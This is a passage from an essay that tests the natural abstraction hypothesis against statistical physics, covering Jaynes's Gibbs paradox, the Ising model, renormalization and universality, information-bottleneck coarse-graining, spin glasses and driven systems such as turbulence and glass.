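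The time between measurements also matters. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas at a fixed temperature, whose energy fluctuates slightly around its average. Someone who measures its pressure and energy once a year learns nothing from one reading about the next, but over a millisecond the fluctuations are highly predictable. For a cubic centimetre of argon, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the argon's microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. About half of those help to predict the microstate a billionth of a second later, but almost none help over a millisecond.

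A gas has a wide gap between its fastest and slowest processes, so many different waiting times lead to the same summary. There is no such gap in a spin glass, a magnetic alloy in which neighbouring atoms pull each other's magnetism in conflicting directions. These conflicts create a huge number of nearly stable arrangements, separated by barriers of many different heights. The alloy's response to an oscillating magnetic field changes with the field's frequency across sixteen powers of ten. In a given waiting time, the alloy can effectively cross only the barriers below a certain height, so the waiting time determines which arrangements belong together. Shalizi and Moore can still name a summary that predicts well, but it is extremely long because it lists the probability of each nearly stable arrangement.

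### What an observer can measure and do

*An Ontology of Representations* argues that even the gas has no unique coarse-graining. Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a macrostate is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is a constant. The positions and speeds of atoms vary continuously, so every macrostate contains infinitely many microstates. To get a finite W, one must divide the possible positions and speeds into small cells and count those instead, but classical mechanics doesn't determine the size of the cells. The essay infers that the macrovariables themselves depend on a choice from outside the physics.

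Cell size alone does not support this inference. Six numbers describe each atom, so halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies W by 2⁶ᴺ for a gas of N atoms. This adds the same amount, 6Nk ln 2, to the entropy of every macrostate. The entropy differences between macrostates therefore do not change, and neither do the temperature and pressure, which depend only on those differences. Quantum mechanics also supplies a natural size for the cells.

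Grouping the microstates by a different property matters more, because it can change how much work an engineer gets from a machine. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) discusses a box with a partition in the middle and gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. Suppose each side holds one mole, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules. If the two gases are different, removing the partition raises the entropy by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are, but the entropy does not change if they are the same gas.

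Following the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, Jaynes imagines two gases that behave identically inside a box and differ only in some other setting. When the two gases mix, every atom could follow the same path as when a single gas mixes with itself, but the entropy would rise only in the first case. So entropy, unlike energy, can't be a property of the microstate. It depends on which microstates an experimenter treats as equivalent, and two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same gas without either making a mistake.

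To show that this has practical consequences, Jaynes invents two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart until the discovery of "whifnium", an imaginary element in which only the second kind dissolves. Before the discovery, chemists lose nothing by ignoring the difference. Afterwards, an engineer could put a whifnium piston between a mole of the first kind and a mole of the second. The second kind would pass through the piston, while the first would push it along. At 20 °C the piston could do up to RT ln 2 of work, or about 1,700 joules, by drawing heat from the room. A chemist who knew of only one argon would find the same gas at the same temperature and pressure before and after, so to them the device would seem to break the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids turning heat into work with no other effect.

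The entropy of mixing therefore depends on the observer's equipment, but a change of opinion alone would not move the piston. Shalizi and Moore's objection that ice behaves as it does whether or not anyone becomes ignorant has much less force against this version of Jaynes's view. No observer could run the device in a cycle as a source of free power, because returning the two argons to their own halves would take more work than the piston had supplied. *Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) makes the dependence on equipment explicit by defining a macroscopic state of a quantum system as one that an observer can infer from macroscopic measurements alone.

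A new way to control a system can matter even if the measurements stay the same. The standard example is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. The nuclei of the hydrogen atoms in a drop of water behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field, a radio pulse can set them rotating in step, and together they produce a signal in a nearby coil. The field's strength varies slightly from place to place, so some nuclei rotate faster than others. Two nuclei whose rates differ by 100 turns per second point in opposite directions after 5 milliseconds, and their contributions cancel. Soon the nuclei point in all directions and the signal disappears. A second pulse then flips them over, which puts the faster nuclei as far behind as they had been ahead. They catch up, and the signal returns.

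Just before the second pulse, the coil registers no signal, as it would if the nuclei had always pointed in random directions. But only nuclei that started in step will produce an echo. The information that they started in step survives in the match between each nucleus's direction and the strength of the field around it, and the experimenter recovers it without measuring any single nucleus.

The echo shows that information inaccessible to a particular set of tools has not necessarily been destroyed. But the nuclei are an unusually orderly case, because each rotates at a nearly constant rate and hardly affects the others. As molecules drift and nuclei disturb their neighbours, the echo fades, and eventually no pulse can bring it back. Reversing the motion of the atoms in a gas would be far harder, because collisions would quickly magnify any error in the reversal.

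### What the observer wants to predict

The last choice is what to predict. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would not help someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth disagreed, because the particle's later position is part of the later microstate, and pressure, temperature and volume summarise what earlier observations can reveal about that microstate.

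Soto objected that pressure and the position of one particle are independent ways of sorting the microstates, so knowing the pressure doesn't help locate the particle. Wentworth answered that observers can't track whatever they like, because their instruments have limited precision and, after a significant time, chaos prevents them from predicting the particle any better than the three quantities allow. They can only choose to discard more information.

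Answering a narrow question about a gas can require less information than the usual summary contains, or information that it leaves out. In the long run, the best forecast for a marked atom is that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and this forecast requires the box's volume but not the pressure. Over shorter times, the atom's rough position is a good summary for predicting where it will be, though the usual summary omits it. Collisions scramble a helium atom's velocity within about a billionth of a second, but they also keep the atom from getting far, so it typically wanders about 3 cm in one second. Someone who saw it in one corner of a litre box could predict its position a second later much better than chance, and would keep some of this advantage for perhaps half a minute.

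Soto then concluded more generally that observers with different senses may have different natural abstractions, because an observer's senses limit which groupings of microstates it can detect, and a natural abstraction summarises only what those senses provide. The same may be true of observers with different goals. Wentworth agreed, which is a significant concession and fits poorly with the statement in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the summary of a gas is the same for humans, aliens and superintelligences.

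Wentworth replies that capable observers overcome the limits they start with. People can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it. Some goals also make a broad stock of concepts useful. If players learn how to win a game only near the end, they do better by gathering resources and information early, whatever the winning condition may be. Wentworth expects agents with goals like this to track many natural abstractions and to pick up others as they need them. This is plausible for very general agents, but it means that the agents and their goals partly explain convergence.

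*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes nearly all convergence in concepts to similarities between minds. According to the essay, two minds share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With all four conditions attached, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts. Wentworth, who limits the claim to fairly general agents in a shared environment, replies that weaker agents may use different subsets of the natural abstractions. An agent could also do without them, but it would need enormously more computation or data.

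Alex Altair suggested making the dispute measurable by testing the prediction that small changes in an agent's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in its abstractions requires vastly different goals. The essay's author liked the idea but knew of no work that had tried it.

The essay's main example, the grid of 36 black and white squares, is limited in what it can show because each game begins with a random arrangement. No square carries any information about another, so the only natural latent is the empty one, and the players' categories come from their goals rather than from the grid. One commenter proposed putting both players on the same board, where each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

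Those categories can become facts about the board if a player uses them to colour it. Suppose one player sometimes makes the 20 squares of the rim white and the 16 in the middle black, and sometimes does the reverse. The colour of any one square then reveals the colours of the other 35, so "rim" and "middle" become natural categories for anyone who has to predict the board, whatever they score points for.

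### Information at a distance and closure

So far, a good summary has been one that keeps the information that is relevant far away. Shalizi and Moore instead use closure, which means that a set of macrovariables can be used to predict its own future without further microscopic detail.

The choices start with what an observer can measure and wants to predict. Two histories of measurements belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for all later measurements. If the present readings do not identify the group, the observer needs another variable. For example, predicting a drifting spacecraft's next position requires its velocity as well as its current position. Similarly, a magnet's response to a field seems to depend on its whole history until the observer includes its present magnetization.

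Other measurements are too detailed. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals line up, and both ends of each rod are alike. An arrow along the rods therefore describes the same alignment whichever way it points, so the observer can ignore which end has the arrowhead. For a given set of starting measurements, this procedure has a unique coarsest result, just as a natural latent is unique for a given division into parts.

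A summary can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. A train that is 10 km from a station and moving away at 60 km/h will be 70 km away in an hour. The number 70 contains everything relevant to the train's position at that moment. A train that is 40 km away and moving away at 30 km/h will also be 70 km away in an hour, but after two hours the first train will be 130 km away and the second 100 km. Closure requires both position and speed, because a closed summary must contain enough information to predict its own next value. But a closed summary isn't necessarily useful. The latest result in a series of coin tosses is closed because knowing the earlier results wouldn't improve a prediction of the next toss, but the latest result doesn't help predict it either.

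Closure also has a physical consequence that does not depend on anyone's interests. *Generalized Stat Mech* uses it to derive a version of the second law. Suppose a macrostate contains a thousand microstates, and the macrovariables completely determine their own future. All thousand microstates must end up in the same later macrostate. If the microscopic laws are reversible, no two can become the same microstate, so the later macrostate must contain at least a thousand, and entropy can't decrease. The proof doesn't require conservation of energy or equilibrium, but it fails whenever a microscopic detail decides a large-scale outcome, as when a Geiger counter clicks, because one macrostate can then lead to several.

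Jaynes similarly advises experimenters that they may choose any macrovariables connected by reproducible relations, such as the gas law. The corresponding entropy will obey the second law as long as they manipulate only those variables. Shalizi and Moore largely agree with Jaynes on this point, despite their dispute with him about ignorance.

### How much objectivity survives?

Once someone has specified the parts, the distance, the instruments and the question, it is a matter of fact which summary is shortest and whether it works. Observers who make the same choices can check one another's results. Summaries of any system are objective in this sense, but that objectivity would be weak if every small change in the choices produced a different summary.

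For a gas, these choices usually make little difference to the summary. Regions of helium from 65 nanometres wide to the full 10 cm of the box all give the temperature to within 1%, although the largest is over a million times wider than the smallest. In a box that takes a day to cool, the same three numbers are enough for most forecasts from about a minute to an hour ahead, and far better instruments would improve those forecasts almost not at all. This insensitivity is good evidence that the summary is a feature of the gas. A spin glass has no comparable range of waiting times over which one summary works, and the random grid has nothing to summarise.

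The width of this range matters most for claim (c), that capable observers will use the same summary. Observers with different senses and goals will make different choices, and the uniqueness theorems do not cover that case. They can still arrive at the same summary if all their choices fall within a range where the answer stays the same.

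## Why are phase transitions the strongest case?

Physicists have tested the stability of summaries most thoroughly near phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the bulk behavior of matter, such as water boiling or hot iron losing its magnetism. They can replace the atoms, alter the forces between them, and see whether the large-scale description changes. They can also solve one model of a magnet exactly, so we can calculate how good its natural latent is, which Wentworth and Lorell did not do for the gas.

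### The direction of a magnet

The solvable model is the Ising model, an idealised magnet that Wilhelm Lenz introduced in 1920, according to Wolfram Science's *The Ising model*. It is a grid of atoms, each with a tiny magnet called a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of neighbours adds −1 to the energy if their spins match and +1 if they differ. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), in units that make the physical constants equal to 1. If all the spins in a square grid point up, reversing one makes it differ from its four neighbours, which raises the energy by 8. At T = 2.0, the new arrangement is about 0.018 (e⁻⁴) times as likely as the old one.

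Nothing in these rules favours up over down. Yet below a critical temperature of about 2.269, most spins in a large sheet settle on the same direction. The average spin, or magnetization, is the model's order parameter, a macrovariable that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. Below the critical temperature, its size is exactly

m = [1 − sinh(2/T)⁻⁴]^(1/8).

At T = 2.0 this gives 0.911, so about 95.6% of the spins point the majority way.

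Suppose an observer knows the temperature of the sheet but not its overall direction. After looking at a single spin, the observer still has about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about that direction. The majority among nine widely spaced spins is wrong about once in 50,000 times, and a block of 100 by 100 spins leaves practically no uncertainty. The direction is therefore redundant across blocks of moderate size.

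The overall direction of the spins also mediates between distant blocks. Two spins a million sites apart share about 0.58 bits of information because both tend to follow that direction. Once the direction is known, even two spins only 20 sites apart share less than a millionth of a bit. The direction, a single bit, therefore accounts for nearly everything that distant blocks have in common, which makes it an approximate natural latent.

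Heating the sheet to T = 3.0 destroys this latent. Each block still has a majority, but only by chance, and two spins 20 sites apart now share less than a ten-millionth of a bit of information. Only the empty latent remains. The observer's instruments, questions and way of dividing the sheet have not changed, so the change must come from the magnet.

Unlike the energy of a gas, the direction is not conserved, and individual spins flip all the time. The direction lasts because reversing it would require a boundary between up and down regions to sweep across the whole sheet, and long boundaries are extremely improbable. Like the counter's room in the earlier example, the direction changes slowly enough to serve as a natural latent.

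Each spin in the model interacts directly with only four neighbours, which keeps calculations about a small block simple. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* sketches a proof that they stay simple after conditioning on the direction of the whole sheet, because knowing the direction has nearly the same effect as applying a weak magnetic field to each spin separately. In a sheet of a million spins at T = 2.0, the sum of the spins is close to either +911,000 or −911,000, with a typical spread of only about 900. A field of 0.00002 makes the upward state about 80 million times as likely as the downward one, but it changes the relative odds of typical arrangements within either state by only about 1%. An observer can thus learn the direction from one block and use it to predict another without modelling everything between them. The argument requires the gap between the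 two likely totals to be much larger than the spread around each, and some systems have no such gap, according to the post.

### One step of renormalization

To see which details matter at large scales, we can divide the sheet into three-by-three blocks of spins and replace each block with a single spin pointing the way most of the block's spins do. We then shrink the picture threefold, so the new spins are as close together as the old ones were. Repeating this block-spin step is a simple form of renormalization.

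At T = 2.3, just above the critical temperature, the correlation length, the distance over which the correlation between spins fades, is about 42 sites. One step reduces it to 14 of the new sites, and three more reduce it to about half a site. By then, neighbouring block spins are almost independent, as they would be in a very hot magnet. A sheet slightly below the critical temperature looks more orderly after each step. At exactly the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite, so dividing it by three leaves it infinite. Repeated steps bring the sheet's description closer to a fixed point, a description that further steps leave unchanged.

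A small change to the magnet is *relevant* if its effect grows under repeated steps and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. If each step shrinks lengths by a factor b and multiplies the effect by bʸ, the change is relevant when y is positive and irrelevant when y is negative. In the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 1 for a deviation from the critical temperature, so the deviation triples at each three-by-three step. For a magnetic field, y is 15/8, so the field grows by a factor of about 7.8 at each step. A change to the forces with y = −1 would shrink to a third at each step, and to less than a fifty-thousandth after ten.

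These growth rates determine quantities that an experimenter can measure without grouping any spins. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and ξ the correlation length. One step turns ξ into ξ/3 and t into 3ʸt, and the power law ξ ∝ t^(−1/y) fits both changes. The exponent 1/y is called ν. In two dimensions ν is 1, so halving the distance from the critical temperature doubles the correlation length.

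The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* treats temperature and magnetic field as the only two relevant variables for magnets of this kind. Changing the lattice arrangement or adding a weak force between second neighbours may shift the critical temperature, but it does not change the exponents.

### The same exponents in water and in magnets

The Ising model represents atoms as arrows on a grid. This is a poor picture of real atoms, and for decades physicists wondered why the model gave such accurate critical exponents. According to Quanta Magazine, Ken Wilson worked out the mathematical explanation in 1971. Substances with very different atoms can approach the same fixed point under repeated coarse-graining, and those that do have the same critical exponents. Physicists call this universality, and they call a set of such substances a universality class.

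A fluid belongs in the same class as a magnet because we can divide space into small cells and treat an occupied cell as an up spin and an empty one as a down spin. Most cells are occupied in the liquid and empty in the vapour. The order parameter is the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour. As water and steam are heated together under pressure, this difference shrinks until it disappears at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Close to that point, the difference is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where T_c is the critical temperature and β is another critical exponent.

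Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculated the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model, which also describes the critical point of water, in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. They found ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, with uncertainties only in the last two digits. The exponent η describes how correlations fade with distance at the critical point. The standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β ≈ 0.326, so getting ten times closer to the critical temperature should reduce the density difference between liquid and vapor by a factor of about 2.1. A simpler theory that ignores fluctuations predicts β = 1/2 and a factor of about 3.2.

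Measurements mostly support the first prediction. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists β = 0.324 ± 0.002 for one liquid–vapour experiment, although another gives 0.341 ± 0.002. In a mixture of two liquids that separate on cooling or heating, the order parameter is the difference in composition between the two layers. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists 0.324 ± 0.005 for perfluoroheptane mixed with carbon tetrachloride, but it also lists values as low as 0.289 and as high as 0.376. Some of this scatter may arise because irrelevant details fade only gradually near the critical point and can still affect measurements that aren't taken close enough to it.

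The agreement extends to magnets whose atoms align along a single axis, and to solutions in which soap-like molecules form clusters. Beyond exponents, *Universal Amplitude Ratios in the 3D Ising Model* compares the strengths of effects just above and just below the transition, and finds rough agreement between fluids, mixtures and magnets.

Some microscopic details survive coarse-graining. Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, lists the features that define the two-dimensional Ising class, which include the number of dimensions, the symmetry between up and down, and sufficiently short-range forces at equilibrium. The exponent β is 1/8 in two dimensions but 0.326 in a three-dimensional magnet. Random fields frozen into a material, or forces with a long enough range, can also change its class. Freeborn stresses that physicists can check these features before measuring any exponents.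 If a class were defined by shared exponents, universality would be true by definition and could not count as evidence.

Universality supports a somewhat different claim from the one the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A law may have only a few parameters, whatever the material, or the present state of one sample may have only a few important collective variables. Shared exponents are evidence for the first kind, and the direction of the Ising magnet is an example of the second. The first kind is still valuable because it concerns the form of the laws, which natural latents don't specify.

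Phases also bear on claim (d), that the summaries are human concepts. People distinguished water from steam long before anyone defined an order parameter, so an everyday distinction matches a physical one. But the match is limited. An engineer can turn liquid water into vapour without boiling it, by heating it at a pressure above the critical value and then lowering the pressure, and there is no moment along that path when the substance stops being liquid and becomes vapour.

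### Letting information pick the variable

Physicists usually rely on their knowledge of a system to choose a coarse-graining. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that renormalization often requires knowing the order parameter or the symmetries in advance. If the right variable is a feature of a magnet, a general method should be able to find it without using any knowledge of magnetism.

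One such method is the information bottleneck, which comes from the theory of data compression. Let V be some data, E something we want to predict from it, and H a compressed record of V. The method chooses the record that minimises

I(V;H) − w × I(H;E).

The first term penalizes each bit of information that H keeps about V. The second rewards each bit that H provides about E, and the weight w sets the size of that reward.

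For example, let V be a fair coin and E a second coin that matches it nine times in ten, so that V gives 0.53 bits of information about E. If each bit about E has weight w, an exact record of V uses 1 bit and contributes 0.53w, so it is better than no record only when w exceeds about 1.88. A noisy record gives slightly more information about E per bit used and becomes worthwhile at w = 1.56. Below that weight, it is best to record nothing. The threshold equals 1/0.8², where 0.8 is the correlation between the coins.

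*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to spins on the surface of a long cylinder. V is one section of the cylinder and E is another, with a buffer between them. The buffer keeps V's immediate neighbours out of E, so details that matter only to those neighbours don't count when H is evaluated.

At the critical point, the correlation between a feature of V and its counterpart in E is e^(−2πΔB/L), where B is the length of the buffer, L is the circumference of the cylinder, and Δ is the feature's scaling dimension. Features with a low Δ have correlations that fade slowly. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetization and 1 for the energy. If the buffer's length equals the cylinder's circumference, the correlation is about 0.46 for the magnetization but only 0.002 for the energy. The ratio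 between the two grows as the buffer gets longer.

Gordon and colleagues prove that, with a long enough buffer, the best H depends on V only through the feature with the lowest scaling dimension, Δ. The same feature is the most relevant under renormalization, although that definition of relevance has a quite different origin. A feature's relevance there is y, the number of dimensions minus Δ, so the lowest Δ gives the highest y. For the magnetization, y is 2 − 1/8 = 15/8, which is the growth rate of the magnetic field that acts on it.

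The proof assumes short-range forces and a single leading feature, and it gives an explicit solution only near the first threshold, where H begins to record anything. The team checked the result on a critical Ising cylinder only three sites in circumference, running the method on samples of the spins with H as a single spin. H was random up to the predicted threshold and followed the magnetization at the edge of V beyond it.

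They found that the best record near the first threshold preserves the symmetries of the system if H can take enough values. But in an example they constructed with a fourfold symmetry, H had only two values, and the best record broke the symmetry. An observer with too little memory may therefore end up with a distorted version of a natural variable.

The closely related real-space mutual information method fixes the number of values that H can take and then maximises I(H;E), so each block keeps as much information as it can about what lies beyond the buffer. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proves that if H keeps all of this information, the forces between the new variables reach no further than those between the old ones. In a chain of spins, this is because the spins to the left and right of a block, excluding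 its immediate neighbours, are independent once the block's H is known, which is a form of mediation.

Such a perfect H usually doesn't exist, because one spin per block can't hold all the information, so the method finds the best H available. A bad choice of H makes the resulting theory more complicated. For example, one could keep a single spin from each block and ignore the rest. This works exactly for a chain, where each remaining spin still interacts only with its nearest neighbours, but Lenggenhager and colleagues cite the two-dimensional Ising model as a case where it fails.

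Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel had earlier trained a neural network to maximise this information. According to Freeborn, the network recovered the majority rule from samples of a two-dimensional Ising magnet, and applying the rule repeatedly gave ν ≈ 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with an exact value of 1. A second test is more impressive, because majority rule is easy to guess for a magnet. Researchers applied the same strategy to a lattice covered with tiles, each spanning two adjacent sites. The known large-scale theory uses a smooth "height" that varies across the lattice and is far from obvious in a picture of the tiles. The method found the height and estimated its scaling dimension as 1.00037, compared with a theoretical value of 1.

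*Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) instead minimises the information that the discarded variables share with one another, a principle that earlier work had shown to be equivalent. None of these methods requires the order parameter as an input, but they do require a definition of what counts as far away. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* notes that the real-space method works best for systems that are spread through space and much the same everywhere.

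### What happens at the critical point

Universality is most exact at the critical point, but the magnet has no short natural latent there. In the two-dimensional model, two spins 20 sites apart share about 0.08 bits of information, and two spins 20,000 sites apart still share about 0.0025 bits. The cylinder shows why no single variable accounts for this. When the buffer is as long as the circumference, the magnetizations on either side of the buffer have a correlation of 0.46, whether the cylinder is a hundred sites around or a million. Neither magnetization is enough to work out the other, so redundancy fails.

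Below the critical temperature, this problem disappears. On a cylinder 100 sites around at T = 2.0, the shared direction persists for billions of sites, so either section reveals it. The magnetization is the best thing to record at both temperatures, but it is a natural latent only at the lower one.

Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, notes that if forces are local and the system is in classical equilibrium, whatever lies between two regions mediates all the correlation between them, even at the critical point. In the Ising model, the 400 spins just outside a 100 by 100 block do this for the block and everything farther out. But 400 spins are a long summary compared with one bit, and the number grows with the block. A few features are enough for predictions about very distant regions, but closer regions require more,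 and with no gap between scales, there is no obvious place to stop adding them.

Renormalization can also produce a simple large-scale theory even when there is no small local mediator. Chen constructs a magnet whose spins form groups within groups, so that distant spins can affect each other directly. At every finite temperature above zero, no buffer of fixed width can screen one region from another. Yet repeated coarse-graining turns the magnet into a collection of independent spins.

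For most purposes, the failure at the critical point is a narrow exception. In the two-dimensional model above its critical temperature, the correlation length exceeds 1,000 sites only within about 0.06% of that temperature. Slightly farther away, regions much larger than 1,000 sites again either share a direction or have nothing in common. But the exception matters here because the two pieces of evidence come from different temperatures. The measured exponents, which show that large-scale laws can be independent of most microscopic detail, apply at the critical temperature, while the best example of a one-bit summary is a magnet well below it.

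### Order that a single patch doesn't reveal

Spin glasses are a harder case because their order has no common direction. The simplest cause is a conflict among three spins in a triangle. If two pairs have lower energy when aligned and the third has lower energy when opposed, no arrangement minimises the energy of all three. In a cold spin glass, each atom may keep a preferred direction for a long time, but these directions vary from atom to atom and average to zero. Physicists therefore look for order by checking whether the same atoms point the same way in two copies of the same alloy, or in one copy at two times.

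Disorder alone does not rule out a short summary. If someone randomly relabelled up and down at each site of an ordinary magnet and altered the forces to match, the labels would average to zero, but an observer who knew the relabelling could still recover the overall direction from any large block. The summary would be one bit, although using it would require a long list of site-by-site instructions. A real spin glass is harder to summarise because no relabelling removes the conflicts between its forces. Lenggenhager and colleagues extend their results to materials with random forces, but their worked example is a chain, which has no such conflicts. Glass-forming liquids are also unresolved, and Freeborn finds no agreed universality class for them.

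Topological phases lack a local order parameter for a different reason. The standard example is the toric code, a quantum system, but a classical model of closed loops on a doughnut-shaped grid shows the main idea. In this model, all patterns of closed loops are equally likely. If we draw a line once around the doughnut, through the hole, and count how many times the loops cross it, moving the line along the doughnut can change the count but not whether it is odd or even. A small patch gives no information about whether the count is odd or even, and two distant patches share no information.

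We can also divide the doughnut into rings, like a bagel cut into segments. Each ring contains a complete line, so each reveals whether the number is odd or even, and two well-separated rings have nothing else in common. This one bit is an exact natural latent between rings, but not between patches. A learner that looks only at small patches will never find this good, short summary of the loop pattern, however many patches it examines. Coarse-graining doesn't need a local order parameter either. Chen points to an exact scheme for the toric code at finite temperature that preserves all the correlations between a region and its surroundings.

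### Does the choice of blocks determine the answer?

*An Ontology of Representations* objects that renormalization involves choices too. A physicist must decide how to group the spins, where to separate short distances from long ones, and which terms to drop from the resulting equations. Different choices can give different flows. The essay concludes that universality holds across materials but not across arbitrary methods of coarse-graining, so the structure it reveals is natural only relative to a method.

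Some results of coarse-graining do depend on the scheme a physicist chooses. If one physicist uses blocks of three by three spins and another uses blocks of five by five, a small deviation from the critical temperature triples after one step for the first and grows fivefold for the second. They will also calculate different forces between the block spins. Chen agrees that the best scheme depends on the case, and Lenggenhager and colleagues argue that no single transformation suits every system.

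But both physicists find y = 1, since 3¹ = 3 and 5¹ = 5. Any scheme that preserves the long-range correlations should give the same exponents and the same number of relevant variables, and group substances into the same classes. The critical temperature doesn't depend on the scheme either, although it varies between materials. The path of the flow, the position of the fixed point among the possible forces, and the formula for the block variable do depend on the scheme.

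The strongest evidence for this comes from methods that use no blocks. Chang and colleagues obtained their exponents from the conformal bootstrap, which starts from the symmetries of the critical state, including the fact that it looks the same at every scale, and rules out exponents that would make its correlations inconsistent. Their value of ν agrees with computer simulations of spins, which give 0.62998 ± 0.00005. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues also found very good agreement between the bootstrap, simulations, approximate renormalization equations and a series expansion in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions* (2022). An artefact of one way of grouping spins would be unlikely to appear in all of these methods, and there would be no reason to expect it in measurements on fluids.

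This answers the objection for the exponents, but not entirely for the variables. Kline and Palmer show that, when all the quantities follow bell curves, choosing how to separate large scales from small ones in a class of renormalization methods is equivalent to choosing what the information bottleneck should predict. If that target is unusual, the "large-scale" variables need not be the ones with long wavelengths. For a magnet, distance is a natural target because any observer occupies one region and receives signals from others. Kline and Palmer suggest that in biology the target could be a function that the organism performs, and the geometry of space may not help much in choosing that function.

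## Does the argument hold for driven and living systems?

The sealed gas and the magnet were both at equilibrium, but few things people have words for are. A candle flame, a storm, a bacterium and a flock of starlings last only while energy flows through them.

At equilibrium, the argument relies on a few quantities being conserved while all other details are quickly lost. A driven system constantly gains and loses energy, so its total energy no longer identifies its state. The energy flow also breaks detailed balance, the condition that every microscopic process happens as often as its reverse. Without detailed balance, no general formula replaces e^(−E/T), which gave the probability of each arrangement of the magnet from its energy alone. Chaos still destroys most of the details of a flame or a storm, but those that survive may take a long description.

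### Any choice of variables has a law

One exact result does carry over. In the 1960s, the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori showed how to derive an exact law of motion for whatever macrovariables someone chooses to follow. In its simplest form, for one variable A in a steady state, measured from its average, the law is

dA/dt = ΩA(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t−s) ds + F(t).

The first term depends on the present value of A, where Ω is a constant. The second is a memory term, in which K(s) weights the value A had a time s ago. F(t) is the effect of the microscopic details A leaves out, and it looks like noise to anyone who knows only A.

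Good and bad variables alike obey such a law, so obeying one doesn't make a variable natural. The difference between them is how long the memory lasts. If K fades long before A changes much, the past values in the integral are all nearly equal to the present one, and the present value is enough to predict A's future as well as the noise allows. If K lasts as long as the changes being forecast, the forecast requires the whole recent history of A.

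Suppose an engineer records the air temperature in a heated room but not the temperature of its walls. The walls store heat, so the room's future air temperature depends on its past as well as its present temperature. If the walls are thin partitions that warm up in a minute, this memory lasts about a minute and hardly affects a forecast for the evening. If they are thick stone, it lasts a day or more. Two stone-walled rooms may both be at 18 °C now and differ by several degrees at midnight because one was hot yesterday and the other was cold. The engineer can shorten the memory by adding the wall temperature as a second variable.

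Jentsch and Lee (2026), in *Hydrodynamics, Renormalization Group, and Universality Classes Far from Equilibrium*, use similar reasoning to explain why the equations for fluids leave out memory. In a wave with a one-hour cycle, a delay of one second shifts the cycle by only a tenth of a degree, and any finite delay matters even less in slower waves. They then build a theory by choosing some variables, listing the symmetries and conservation laws, and writing down every term that these allow. For an incompressible fluid, choosing only the velocity leads to the standard Navier–Stokes equation, with viscosity as its only adjustable number. This procedure doesn't require equilibrium, but it begins with the choice of variables, which they call "a highly nontrivial task". They also name glassy systems as a case where memory can't be ignored.

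### Rolls, glass and turbulence

A shallow layer of liquid on a warm plate stays still if the plate is only slightly warmer than the surface. Above a threshold, warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks in regular rolls. Just past the threshold, almost every disturbance dies out quickly, while the rolls grow slowly. Their strength A follows, to a good approximation,

dA/dt = εA − gA³,

where ε measures the distance past the threshold and g is a constant. The rolls settle at a strength of √(ε/g), after a time of roughly 1/ε. Four times closer to the threshold, they are half as strong and take four times as long to form, so the gap between slow and fast processes widens. No conservation law protects A. It changes slowly because growth and decay nearly cancel. In a tidy row of parallel rolls, the direction in which any one roll turns also reveals the direction of the others, which makes that direction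 redundant in the sense that a natural latent requires.

Glass has no clear gap between fast and slow rearrangements. As a liquid cools towards a glass, its molecules rearrange at widely different rates, and the memory of an earlier arrangement often fades as exp(−(t/τ)ᵇ), with b less than 1. In an ordinary process, where b is 1, losing 90% of the memory takes about 22 times as long as losing the first 10%. With b = 0.5, it takes about 480 times as long. André Kovacs demonstrated the consequences with a polymer in the 1960s. He brought a sample to a temperature and pressure at which its volume was already at the equilibrium value, but the sample swelled and then shrank back. Temperature, pressure and volume would have been enough to predict what a gas would do next, but predicting the polymer's behaviour also required knowing its history.

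Turbulence lacks a gap in timescales for a different reason. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and in Kolmogorov's standard theory an eddy of width ℓ turns over in a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so an eddy half as wide takes 63% as long. Whatever cutoff size a forecaster chooses, the largest eddies left out change almost as slowly as the smallest ones kept, so the memory lasts about as long as the motions to be predicted.

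Coarse-graining fails only partly for turbulence. When a wind of 15 metres per second blows past an obstacle a metre wide, the smallest eddies are roughly 30,000 times narrower than the largest. Capturing them requires recording the velocity at about 30 trillion points per cubic metre. That is still nearly a trillion times fewer than the number of molecules, and the Navier–Stokes equation works well at that level. But there is no further reduction to a handful of numbers that would predict how one particular flow develops.

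### A pressure that depends on the wall

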